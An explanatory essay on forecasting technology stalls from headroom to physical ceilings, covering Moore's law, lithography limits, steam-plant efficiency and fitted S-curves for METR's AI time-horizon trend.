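# Distance to a physical ceiling as a sign that a technology trend will stall

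## Stalls, ceilings and how to measure the distance between them

Technology forecasters often take a quantity that engineers have improved for years, such as the efficiency of an engine or the number of transistors on a chip, and project its rate of improvement forward. This works until the trend slows. The forecaster then has to decide whether the slowdown is temporary or the technology is approaching a limit, and the record of past improvement may not settle the question. For some quantities, scientists can calculate a physical limit without using the trend. The distance between today's value and that limit is separate evidence, and it can sometimes settle the question.

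A nearby physical limit is a strong reason to expect growth to stop, but a distant one only rules out one explanation for a slowdown. Suppose two quantities each doubled every two years for two decades, and each now takes four years to double. The first is at four-fifths of its calculated physical limit, and the second is at a ten-thousandth of its own. The first cannot double again, while the second has room for thirteen more doublings, so its limit doesn't explain why it slowed. The cause must be something else, perhaps a lack of money or demand, or a component that nobody can yet make well enough. Whether growth recovers depends on that cause, which can't be identified from the distance to the limit.

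Progress in computer chess slowed only temporarily. Ayres (1987) reported in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* that the best programs were still well below the best human players, that their progress had slowed, and that nobody was still predicting when the gap would close. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

### The headroom calculation

A *performance measure* is the quantity whose improvement a forecaster tracks, such as speed, efficiency, cost or error. A *stall* is a long period of little or no improvement in a measure that had been improving steadily. Whether a technology has stalled can depend on the measure. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that manufacturers afterwards kept clock frequencies between 1 and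 6 GHz and put several processor cores on a chip instead. Clock speed stalled while transistor density kept rising.

A *ceiling* is a value that a performance measure cannot pass under stated conditions. A *floor* is the same thing for a quantity that falls, such as cost. *Headroom* is the distance that remains, as a ratio: the ceiling divided by the present value or, for a floor, the present value divided by the floor. The *doubling time* is the time in which the measure doubles, and it lengthens when growth slows. (For a floor, read halvings.)

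From the last two quantities a date follows. After n doublings a measure has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ, so it meets its ceiling when 2ⁿ equals the headroom:

years to the ceiling = log₂(headroom) × doubling time

If a trend doubles every two years and has tenfold headroom, it has about 3.3 doublings left (log₂ 10) and will reach its ceiling in about 6.6 years. Ten-thousandfold headroom allows 13.3 doublings, which take about 27 years. A thousand times more headroom therefore only quadruples the wait here.

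Because the time remaining depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the ceiling and the current level, a factor-of-two error in the estimated ceiling moves the date by one doubling time. That error is negligible when a hundred doublings remain, but as large as the remaining time itself when only one does. An error in the doubling time changes the entire interval in proportion, however many doublings remain.

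The result is the earliest date on which the measure could reach its ceiling if growth does not speed up, not a forecast that it will. The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time, which is the assumption most likely to fail near a ceiling. Ayres argued that each increment of progress costs more as a technology advances, and took his best evidence from petroleum refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into gasoline, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its successors of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved on their predecessors by 21.7, 35.3 and 25.3 percent. After 1942 there was no further gain. This is one industry, and Ayres admitted that such data are scarce, but the pattern fits what research managers report. In the economic model *GATE* (2025), the growth rates for hardware and software efficiency likewise shrink as each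 approaches its theoretical maximum. A measure that slows like this reaches its ceiling after the calculated date or levels off below the ceiling.

The same date is also the latest at which the trend can still be running at its present pace. Physicists have mostly used it in this sense, most often for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months to two years. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if all of its mass were available as energy for computing. Quantum mechanics allows a system with average energy E at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc², one kilogram is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

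Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for each kilogram. Its headroom is 5.4 × 10³⁵, or 119 doublings, which would take 237 years at two years per doubling and 178 years at 18 months. Published estimates of when Moore's law would reach Lloyd's limit differ even more. Markov puts it at 150 years, while Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has the law ending by 2250. A different starting machine or doubling time could account for this gap. *Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) assumes a civilization has all the energy it could ever use in an expanding universe and finds that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. At 18 months per doubling, that is 400 doublings, a headroom of roughly 10¹²⁰.

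*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets physical limits aside as too distant to affect when advanced AI arrives, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes the same view of physical limits on the economy this century. But whether a ceiling is far off depends on how quickly the trend doubles. According to the 2023 paper, people use about 0.01 percent of the energy that reaches the Earth, so energy use could grow ten-thousandfold before reaching that ceiling. At 2 percent growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and would reach the ceiling in about 465 years. At 30 percent, the sort of rate that "explosive growth" usually refers to, it would get there in about 35 years. Energy use need not grow as fast as output, so the paper's conclusion may well hold.

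Markov cites a third estimate for Moore's law alongside the 150 and 600 years. In the semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time, the estimate was 10 to 20 years, based on technological and economic grounds.

### Five kinds of ceiling

One trend can have three dates, the furthest at least thirty times as far off as the nearest, because each is based on a different kind of ceiling.

A *law-based limit* follows from a law of nature. The standard example is the Carnot bound on heat engines. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and rejects it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. The bound depends on the two temperatures, so only a hotter source or a colder sink raises it. All law-based limits have conditions like this, which are easy to leave out when repeating the limit. Lloyd's figure is for one kilogram, and a heavier computer may exceed it. The Landauer limit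 on the energy needed for computing applies only to operations that erase information.

A *design-bound limit* holds for one design, material or process. In the late 1970s chip makers printed circuits with optical aligners, which project a pattern onto silicon with light, and experts calculated the finest line an aligner could ever print. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reconstructs the calculation. The finest line equals a process constant times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of lens size. With a constant of 1, the shortest practical wavelength of 0.24 micrometres and an aperture of 0.167, the limit was 1.44 micrometres. The formula is sound, but the inputs depended on the lenses and light-sensitive coatings of the day, and on chip makers' demand for a depth of focus three times the width of the line. Better lenses, better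 coatings or a shallower depth of focus would each lower the limit, and by 1994 the industry's estimate was near 0.2 micrometres.

At a *regime barrier*, further progress remains possible but abruptly becomes more expensive. Aircraft meet one at the speed of sound. Ayres explains that turbulence rises sharply there, so an aircraft needs much more power. Concorde flew faster than sound but burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its subsonic rivals. Such a barrier depends as much on what buyers will pay as on the physics, so a cheaper source of power would move it, as would a customer with different priorities, such as an air force. The headroom formula still works for a regime barrier, but it gives the date when costs jump, and progress may continue after that if somebody chooses to pay.

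Regime barriers are also the most likely to come as a surprise. Ayres compares them to a chasm that a traveller on a flat plain sees only from close by. His example is nuclear fusion. The hydrogen bomb had followed the fission bomb so quickly that most scientists expected fusion reactors to be little harder than fission reactors, until researchers found unknown instabilities in the hot plasma. Headroom is the distance to a known ceiling, but a nearer one may exist. Markov suggests that engineering problems with a new technology can be the first sign of it.

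A *cost floor* is a price below which forecasters assume a product cannot fall, usually because of its materials. If a battery contains $40 worth of metal, even the most efficient factory cannot keep selling it for $30. The floor depends on the price of the metal and how much of it each battery needs. A new mine, a thinner electrode or a chemistry that uses cheaper materials can lower the floor, and a shortage can raise it. A cost floor is the least physical of the ceilings discussed here, though the word "materials" makes it sound more like a physical limit.

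The last kind of ceiling comes from the trend's own data. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to past performance. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), the two curves they use most, the logistic and the Gompertz, both contain a term L for the technology's upper limit. A forecaster can take L from physics or, more simply, use the value that best fits the data. The second method gives a *fitted asymptote*, a ceiling with no mechanism behind it. It depends on growth following the chosen curve, and a few more years of data can change it a lot. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) warns that accuracy falls considerably when the assumed shape is wrong.

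Markov sorted the limits on computing by where they arise: fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. He found that engineers can often get round the limits of technologies already in use, while limits on energy and power derived from first principles are "very loose", meaning that practice is nowhere near them. He concludes that reasonably tight limits are rare, which makes it harder to forecast with ceilings. If that holds outside computing, most ceilings close enough to matter will be ones that engineers might get round. The Carnot bound is an exception because it is both firm and near, and it would be useful to know how many others there are.

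### Three tests for a proposed ceiling

Given a claim that some trend is near its ceiling, a forecaster can put three questions to it.

*Was the ceiling estimated independently of the trend?* If L is estimated from the slowdown, as a fitted asymptote is, using it as evidence about the slowdown counts the same data twice. Partial failures are harder to spot, because a formula based on physical law can still take inputs from current practice. The physics in the lithography calculation was independent of the trend, but the aperture of 0.167 came from the aligners that dominated the market before 1980. Those aligners focused light with mirrors that engineers could hardly enlarge further, a difficulty that aligners with glass lenses did not have.

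A physical ceiling may not bound the measure that the forecast is about. *GATE* notes that many standard algorithms already match a proven lower bound on how fast their running time must grow with the size of the input, so they cannot improve on that measure. But the bound concerns very large inputs. Markov notes that the best methods known for multiplying huge numbers take only slightly longer than reading the digits, yet are slower than simpler methods on numbers of fewer than 1,000 bits. The bound is therefore almost no help in forecasting the speed of everyday arithmetic. Usefulness is even less closely tied to the quantities that physics limits. Ayres observes that raising a furnace from 1,300 to 1,350 °C was of little use to a nineteenth-century ironmaster, whereas going from 1,500 to 1,550 °C made large-scale steelmaking possible, because refining iron into steel takes about 1,540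 °C.

Whether another design could escape a ceiling depends on how broadly the forecaster has framed the question. A limit on aligners with mirrors need not apply to other aligners, and a limit on all aligners need not apply to other ways of making chips. Lloyd's bound is as hard to escape by redesign as any ceiling can be, because a given amount of energy allows the same total number of operations per second however many processors share it.

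Applied to the examples above, the tests come out as follows.

| Proposed ceiling | Independent of the trend? | What it bounds | Can another design escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second (law-based) | Yes | Speed per kilogram, not price or usefulness | No |
| 1.44-micrometre lines (design-bound) | Only in part | The width of the printed line, for given lenses and coatings | Yes |
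| Speed of sound (regime barrier) | Yes | The cost of going faster, not speed itself | In part: a better shape lowers the cost |
| Metal in a battery (cost floor) | Mostly; metal prices respond to demand | Price, for a given chemistry | Yes |
| Fitted L (asymptote) | No | Whatever the forecaster plotted | Unknown, since it has no mechanism |

### Constant and Foster

Two well-known early works argued that physics can reveal a technology's limit before engineers run into it. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant called such a limit a "presumptive anomaly", meaning that the existing system still works perfectly well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail, or do badly, under conditions its users expect to reach. Constant's case was the aircraft piston engine. According to Henderson's summary of the book, aerospace engineers predicted the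 engine's limits from fundamental physics. While propeller aircraft were still getting faster, theory implied that they would run into trouble, because a propeller loses efficiency as its blade tips near the speed of sound.

The speed ceiling on propeller aircraft was calculated from aerodynamics, not inferred from a flattening speed curve. Engineers who took it seriously turned to the jet engine to escape it. The calculation was therefore a good reason to expect propeller aircraft to stop getting faster, but a poor reason to expect the same of aircraft in general.

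Richard Foster, a management consultant, generalized the claim in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), a book about when firms should abandon a mature technology. He argued that a sailing ship can go only as fast as its sails' efficiency at turning wind into motion allows, however much shipbuilders refine it. Business schools adopted the idea. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists sailing ships, copper wire and semiconductors as technologies with a physical limit at the top of their S-curve, but warns students that the curve is not "a magic forecasting tool". Henderson cites both authors to dispute them with evidence from lithography.

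Foster's example is weaker than Constant's. The old ships were slow largely because water dragged on their heavy hulls. Racing yachts that lift their hulls out of the water on hydrofoils now sail at more than twice the speed of the wind. A forecaster who took the old ships' top speed as the limit on sailing would have mistaken a limit of their design for one set by physical law.

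## Why slowing growth alone does not reveal a ceiling

The simplest of the S-shaped curves that forecasters fit to a slowing trend is the *logistic curve*. It assumes that growth is proportional to the level already reached, and that a brake on growth strengthens as the level nears the ceiling. If G is the present value of the performance measure and K is the ceiling (the L of the fitted curves described earlier), then

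proportional growth rate = r(1 − G/K)

where r is the rate at which the measure grew when it was tiny compared with K. A rate of 0.40 a year means that the measure grows by about 49 percent in a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

On this curve, the share of its original speed that a trend has lost equals the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling it has lost 1 percent of its speed, at 10 percent it has lost 10 percent, and at half the ceiling it has lost half. With r at 0.40 the timetable looks like this:

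| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate per year | Doubling time at that rate | Years until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.396 | 1.75 years | 11.5 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 5.5 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 2.3 years | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 3.5 years | 0 |

Slowing growth gives a late warning. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is 0.36 instead of 0.40, a difference that ordinary year-to-year scatter would hide. Five and a half years later it is 0.20, half the original rate. The curve also shows why the headroom calculation gives only an earliest date. At its original pace, the trend would go from a tenth of the ceiling to the ceiling in 5.8 years, but on the logistic it is only a little past halfway by then, and it takes 11 years to reach nine-tenths.

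### The implied ceiling

Turning the equation round gives a ceiling from two growth rates. If growth started at r and has fallen to g, then

implied headroom = K/G = r / (r − g)

If growth has fallen from 0.40 to 0.30 a year, the headroom is the original rate divided by the drop, 0.40 / 0.10, or 4. The trend is therefore at a quarter of its implied ceiling and has two doublings left.

Suppose the known physical limit is 10,000 times the present value. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, the growth rate would so far have fallen only from 0.40 to 0.39996. The observed drop of 0.10 is 2,500 times as large, so the known limit can't be causing it.

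When growth has slowed only slightly, small errors in the measured rates greatly change the implied ceiling. If growth has fallen from 0.40 to 0.38, the implied headroom is 20. But if each rate is uncertain by 0.01, the true fall could be as large as 0.04, which implies a headroom of about 10, or as small as zero, which implies no ceiling.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. On the Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of K/G, so it falls from the start. If a measure doubled while its growth rate fell from 0.40 to 0.30, the logistic curve puts the ceiling at 2.5 times the present value and the Gompertz curve puts it at 8 times. A Gompertz curve can even fit a ceiling 10,000 times the present value, if the measure grew about 21-fold while its growth rate fell by a quarter. Anyone who proposed this would have to explain how such a distant limit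 already hinders engineers.

The same curve can also arise without a physical ceiling. Suppose that a technology improves at a rate proportional to what firms spend on research. If they cut spending by a quarter, growth falls from 0.40 to 0.30, as in the example. If spending keeps falling, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, the performance measure can follow an exact logistic curve and level off. The apparent ceiling is then the level reached when firms stopped spending. New funding would restart growth in this case, but not at a physical ceiling. A forecaster could distinguish the two cases by looking at research budgets, but not from the curve alone.

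### Fitted ceilings tend to come out too low

In practice, forecasters fit the whole curve to all the data rather than comparing two growth rates. They let a computer choose the ceiling, the growth rate and the date of the *inflection*, the point at half the ceiling where a logistic rises fastest in absolute terms. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on energy forecasting, Wagenvoort (2026) found that overestimates and underestimates of the ceiling don't cancel out over many such fits.

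Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 histories of a technology whose true ceiling was known, added random noise, hid the data after a certain point and fitted a logistic to the rest. When the visible data ended at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 0.4 of the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55. The median fit also placed the inflection 7 years ahead when it was 10 years ahead. The bias faded only once 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible. It appeared under three kinds of noise and on both logistic and Gompertz curves.

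Non-linear least squares, a more common fitting method, had a slightly better median estimate (0.7 of the true ceiling) but a much wider spread. The middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. A curve that reaches a low ceiling soon and one that reaches a high ceiling later both begin as the same exponential, so many combinations of ceiling and inflection date fit the early data nearly equally well. In Wagenvoort's simulations, estimates of the growth rate and the size of the noise had little bias at every stage.

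The thesis is about adoption, such as the installed capacity of solar panels, where the ceiling is the size of the market. But the bias comes from the shape of the curve and the missing data, so it should also affect performance measures that follow a logistic curve. A ceiling estimate that is too low makes a stall look closer than it is. The rule about 30 to 40 percent is hard to apply because the share of the curve that is visible depends on the true ceiling, which is unknown. A forecaster whose data end at 5 percent of the true ceiling, and who gets the median fit, will believe that they end at 12.5 percent.

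Wagenvoort's proposed correction takes advantage of the reliable growth rate:

1. Fit the curve in the ordinary way. Keep the growth rate and the noise, and distrust the ceiling.
2. Simulate many artificial histories with that growth rate and noise and a ceiling chosen in advance. Cut them off at various stages and fit each one.
3. Work out, for each stage, how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the chosen one.
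4. Find the stage whose fits put the inflection as far from the last data point as the fit to the real data does. Divide the real fitted ceiling by the shortfall at that stage, then estimate the other quantities again.

At 5 percent of the curve, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. But the test conditions were favorable. The correction needs the right model of the noise, and it worked less well when Wagenvoort doubled the noise from 0.1 to 0.2. The real solar data have an estimated noise of about 0.52, and the electric-car data contain only 15 annual observations. Wagenvoort therefore offers the corrected solar projection, in which capacity grows about fivefold between 2024 and 2030, as an illustration of the method. The procedure also assumes that the data follow an S-curve,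 so it can raise a ceiling estimate that is too low, but it can't show that a ceiling is causing a slowdown.

### Fixing the ceiling from outside

If physics supplies K, most of this difficulty disappears. The logistic can then be rewritten as

−ln(K/G − 1) = r(t − t₀)

where t is the date and t₀ the date of the inflection. With K known, the left-hand side is a number that the forecaster can calculate for every year. Plotted against time these numbers form a straight line, and an ordinary regression gives its slope, r, and the date at which it crosses zero, t₀. Two unknowns remain instead of three, and Wagenvoort shows that the estimates of both are then nearly unbiased.

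If the assumed ceiling, K, is too low, the points bend upwards instead of forming a line, and the regression gives too high a growth rate and too early an inflection. If K is too high, the growth rate comes out too low and the inflection too late. When the data come from early in the curve, the estimated inflection shifts by ln(assumed K / true K) / r. With r at 0.40 per year, a K at half its true value puts the inflection 1.7 years too early, which is one doubling time, and a K ten times too high puts it 5.8 years too late. The bend in the points is too slight to reveal the error this early in the curve.

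K should be the ceiling that actually slows the trend, and a correct physical limit may not be that ceiling. With K fixed at Lloyd's limit, a logistic curve for computer speed would be practically exponential over any period for which anyone needs a forecast. The fit would show no slowdown in that period, even if chip factories or budgets caused one. A K taken from outside the data is most useful when the limit is close enough to bend the curve already and the forecaster has good reason to think that no other limit comes first.

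### A sigmoid for AI time horizons

Nobody has a physical estimate of K for the most widely discussed trend in AI, the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, so people have argued about its future from fitted curves. (Whether AI capability has any ceiling is a separate question.) The data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

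Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged the exponential reading in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had earlier considered a sigmoid and placed its inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18, which must be in minutes, since GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

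The gap in fit is weak evidence because the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimize squared error in the horizon itself, then scored the fits on that same quantity, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. They also say that they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

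A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, so METR's measurements from mid-2025 give a rough figure for the plateau. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), lists them as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating to the claimed inflection on 6 June gives about 1 hour 43 minutes, which implies a plateau of just under three and a half hours.

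A curve with that plateau fits the early models badly. To rise as fast as horizons did between o3 and GPT-5, it must have an early doubling time of about three months, less than half the seven months that METR observed. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of under half a minute, but the measured horizon is about 4 minutes. That is a tenfold error on a logarithmic scale, but it barely affects the score because the fit is scored in squared minutes, where the error is about 13, less than half the sigmoid's average.

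Growth was not slowing in mid-2025 either. By the time a logistic reaches its inflection, its relative growth rate has halved, so its doubling time should have doubled. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The implied-ceiling formula gives a negative number for a trend that speeds up, so it can't be used to estimate a ceiling here.

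New models soon passed the plateau. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues published. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is above the plateau.

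By November 2026 the gap was much wider. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly eight times the implied plateau, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A logistic curve can double only once more after its inflection point, but the longest measured horizon doubled almost four times in the seventeen and a half months after 6 June 2025.

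Ge and colleagues' second model treats a horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the total slows when one part levels off and stops growing only when both do. This is another way the implied ceiling can be wrong. If two parts each contribute 0.20 a year and the first one stalls, total growth falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the implied headroom is 2, however much room the second part has left.

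Ge and colleagues' fit put the inflection point for base models at November 2024 and the one for reasoning at June 2026. Five months after the second date, METR's doubling time showed no sign of that inflection. The model can still be consistent with this if a further breakthrough has added a third sigmoid, and Ge and colleagues argue that continued exponential growth needs new breakthroughs. They may well be right, but then growth will plateau when breakthroughs stop, and we can't predict when that will happen from past time horizons.

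The sigmoid's failure doesn't establish that the exponential will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable statistical models fit an earlier version of METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR declines to fit a logistic, partly because it has seen no slowing. It adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. That objection also applies to a fitted inflection point far in the future, so the original sigmoid was no evidence against an early plateau.

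A real slowdown in this trend could also happen without a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computing, because developers can raise that share from small to large only once. If growth did fall back to threefold a year, the formula would imply a headroom of 1.9, and the trend would pass the implied ceiling in about seven months. As of November 2026, the slowdown had not come. The trend was still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year.

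### How far the November figures can be trusted

The figures of 27 hours and three and a half hours come from different sets of tasks. METR had to change the set because too few of the tasks were still hard for models, and a test that models have nearly mastered can't measure further gains. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. Because a correction like this mostly affects the recent end of the data, it moves a fitted ceiling.

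According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

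*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times affect METR's estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the 27-hour estimate is too high by that factor of 2.3, the true figure is nearly 12 hours, still more than three times the implied plateau. One untested possibility is that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

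A more basic criticism concerns the unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's earlier tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes a person. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

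Their finding implies that if AI ability had improved at a steady pace, horizons would have grown quickly at first and more slowly once they passed 30 minutes. A forecaster fitting an S-curve could have mistaken that slowdown for an approaching ceiling. The finding gives the sigmoid little support, though, because all the growth since June 2025 has taken place above 30 minutes, where each doubling of the horizon meant roughly the same increase in difficulty on the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined. They did not analyse the November tasks, so the relation may be different at 27 hours.

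Progress on other work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Real research is messier than METR's tasks and success is harder to define, so the two measures could differ this much without either being wrong. Naam's evidence shows a lower growth rate, but it does not show that the rate is falling, which the formula for the implied ceiling requires.

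## Efficiency limits in heat engines and photosynthesis

A performance measure that is a fraction of a whole cannot exceed 100 percent. A power station that turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity can improve at most 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings, because no machine gives out more energy than it takes in. Physics often sets a lower ceiling, which can be calculated without data on the trend. If known limits help forecasters anywhere, they should help with measures like these. Two such measures with long records are the efficiency of heat engines, which turn heat into work, and the efficiency of photosynthesis, by which plants turn sunlight into biomass.

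### The Carnot bound for steam

Every heat engine has to throw some of its heat away. Heat that enters at a temperature Thot brings entropy with it, in an amount equal to the heat divided by the temperature. Total entropy can't fall, and work carries none away. The waste heat, which leaves at the lower temperature Tcold, must therefore carry out at least as much entropy as came in. This fixes the least heat that the engine can waste, and the rest is the most work that it can do:

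maximum efficiency = 1 − Tcold/Thot

Large steam plants have long run at about 565 °C (838 K). With cooling water at 25 °C (298 K), the Carnot bound is 1 − 298/838, or 64 percent. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) lists 13 power plants, including a British coal plant at West Thurrock that ran between these temperatures at 36 percent efficiency.

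Part of the shortfall comes from using 565 °C in the Carnot formula. Only the last of the heat enters the steam at that temperature. The boiler must first warm and boil the water, and the heat for this enters at lower temperatures, where it can do less work. Gordon (1992) puts the theoretical limit for steam plants at about 48 percent in *Forward into the Past*, a study of productivity in American power stations. The Carnot formula gives the same figure for an engine that takes in all its heat at 300 °C.

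### Why American steam plants stopped improving

Gordon's account of the stall draws on Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989). The thermal efficiency of American plants rose from 3 percent in 1880 to 22 percent in 1947, then levelled off at about 33 percent in the late 1950s and stayed there. The National Research Council's *Coal* (1995) still put the average at 33 percent. The best plants were much more efficient than the average but stopped improving at about the same time. *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves* (Yeh and Rubin, 2007) reports that the most efficient coal plant in the country converted 8 percent of its heat to electricity in 1900 and 40 percent in 1960. The best new plants of the 1980s converted only 37 or 38 percent.

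A forecaster in 1960 could have applied the headroom calculation. Efficiency had risen from 8 to 40 percent in 60 years, doubling every 26 years on average. At that pace, the best plants would have reached the steam-plant limit of 48 percent in 7 years and the Carnot bound of 64 percent for 565 °C in less than 18. The old rate of improvement therefore had to end by about 1967 if the steam-plant limit was right, and by 1978 even if engineers could reach the Carnot bound. That warning would have been correct and useful, but the improvement ended almost at once because of the limitations of the metal.

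Engineers had raised efficiency mainly by using hotter steam at higher pressure. Yeh and Rubin report that the maximum rose from about 260 °C and 7 bar in 1900 to about 593 °C and 276 bar in the 1950s. Each step needed stronger steel, and after the Second World War engineers could use alloys developed for aircraft and artillery. Above about 221 bar, water turns into steam without boiling, and plants that run at such pressures are called *supercritical*. The 40 percent plant, at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, was supercritical. It began with steam at 649 °C, but its operators later ran it at 610 °C, according to Power Magazine.

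By the late 1960s, boiler tubes in supercritical plants were suffering from fatigue and *creep*, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. TTE's *Steam Pressure Systems* (2014), a teaching text, gives 565 °C as the creep limit of stainless steel. Deposits from the boiler walls also damaged the turbines. Gordon reports that raising the steam temperature by 100 °F (56 °C) between the 1950s and the 1960s made corrosion fifty times as active. Manufacturers had once waited for experience with one design before attempting the next, but in the postwar rush they planned each advance before the previous one had run long enough to reveal its faults, which made such surprises more likely. Supercritical units fell from 63 percent of new installations in 1970–74 to 6 percent in 1981–82.

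Steel did not set an absolute limit, however. Gordon writes that the alloys needed for higher efficiency rose steeply in cost, which makes the stall a regime barrier in the sense introduced earlier. The barrier was at a higher efficiency where coal was more expensive. Utilities in Europe and Japan adopted improved supercritical plants roughly twenty years after American utilities retreated from the technology, and Yeh and Rubin report efficiencies of 42 to 44 percent for those plants in the 1990s. They also cite a study's estimate that 49 to 53 percent would be feasible by 2050 with better materials. If that is right, the 48 percent limit partly reflected the steam conditions of its time.

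Regulation is a rival explanation for the stall, since scrubbers that remove sulphur from the exhaust use energy. Gordon rejects it as the original cause because the trouble began with equipment built in the early 1960s, whereas utilities' response to environmental rules is usually dated from 1970. Regulation explains the later decline better, as does weak demand for new plants from the late 1970s, which favored smaller units, for which supercritical designs paid off less. According to Blackwell's synopsis of Hirsh's book, most industry managers did not recognize how severe the technical problems were, or did not want to believe it.

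### The Curzon–Ahlborn estimate

The best American power plants stopped improving at 40 percent efficiency. An engine reaches the Carnot bound only if it runs infinitely slowly, and so delivers no power, because heat flows without loss only between bodies at almost the same temperature. In 1975 the physicists Curzon and Ahlborn derived a well-known formula for the efficiency of an engine that delivers the most power it can, and for these plants it gives the same 40 percent.

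In their model, the working fluid is cooler than the heat source and warmer than the sink, and heat flows in proportion to those two differences. Everything inside the engine is ideal. Larger differences make the heat flow faster, but they leave the engine a narrower range of temperatures to work between. Power peaks at an intermediate point, where

efficiency at maximum power = 1 − √(Tcold/Thot)

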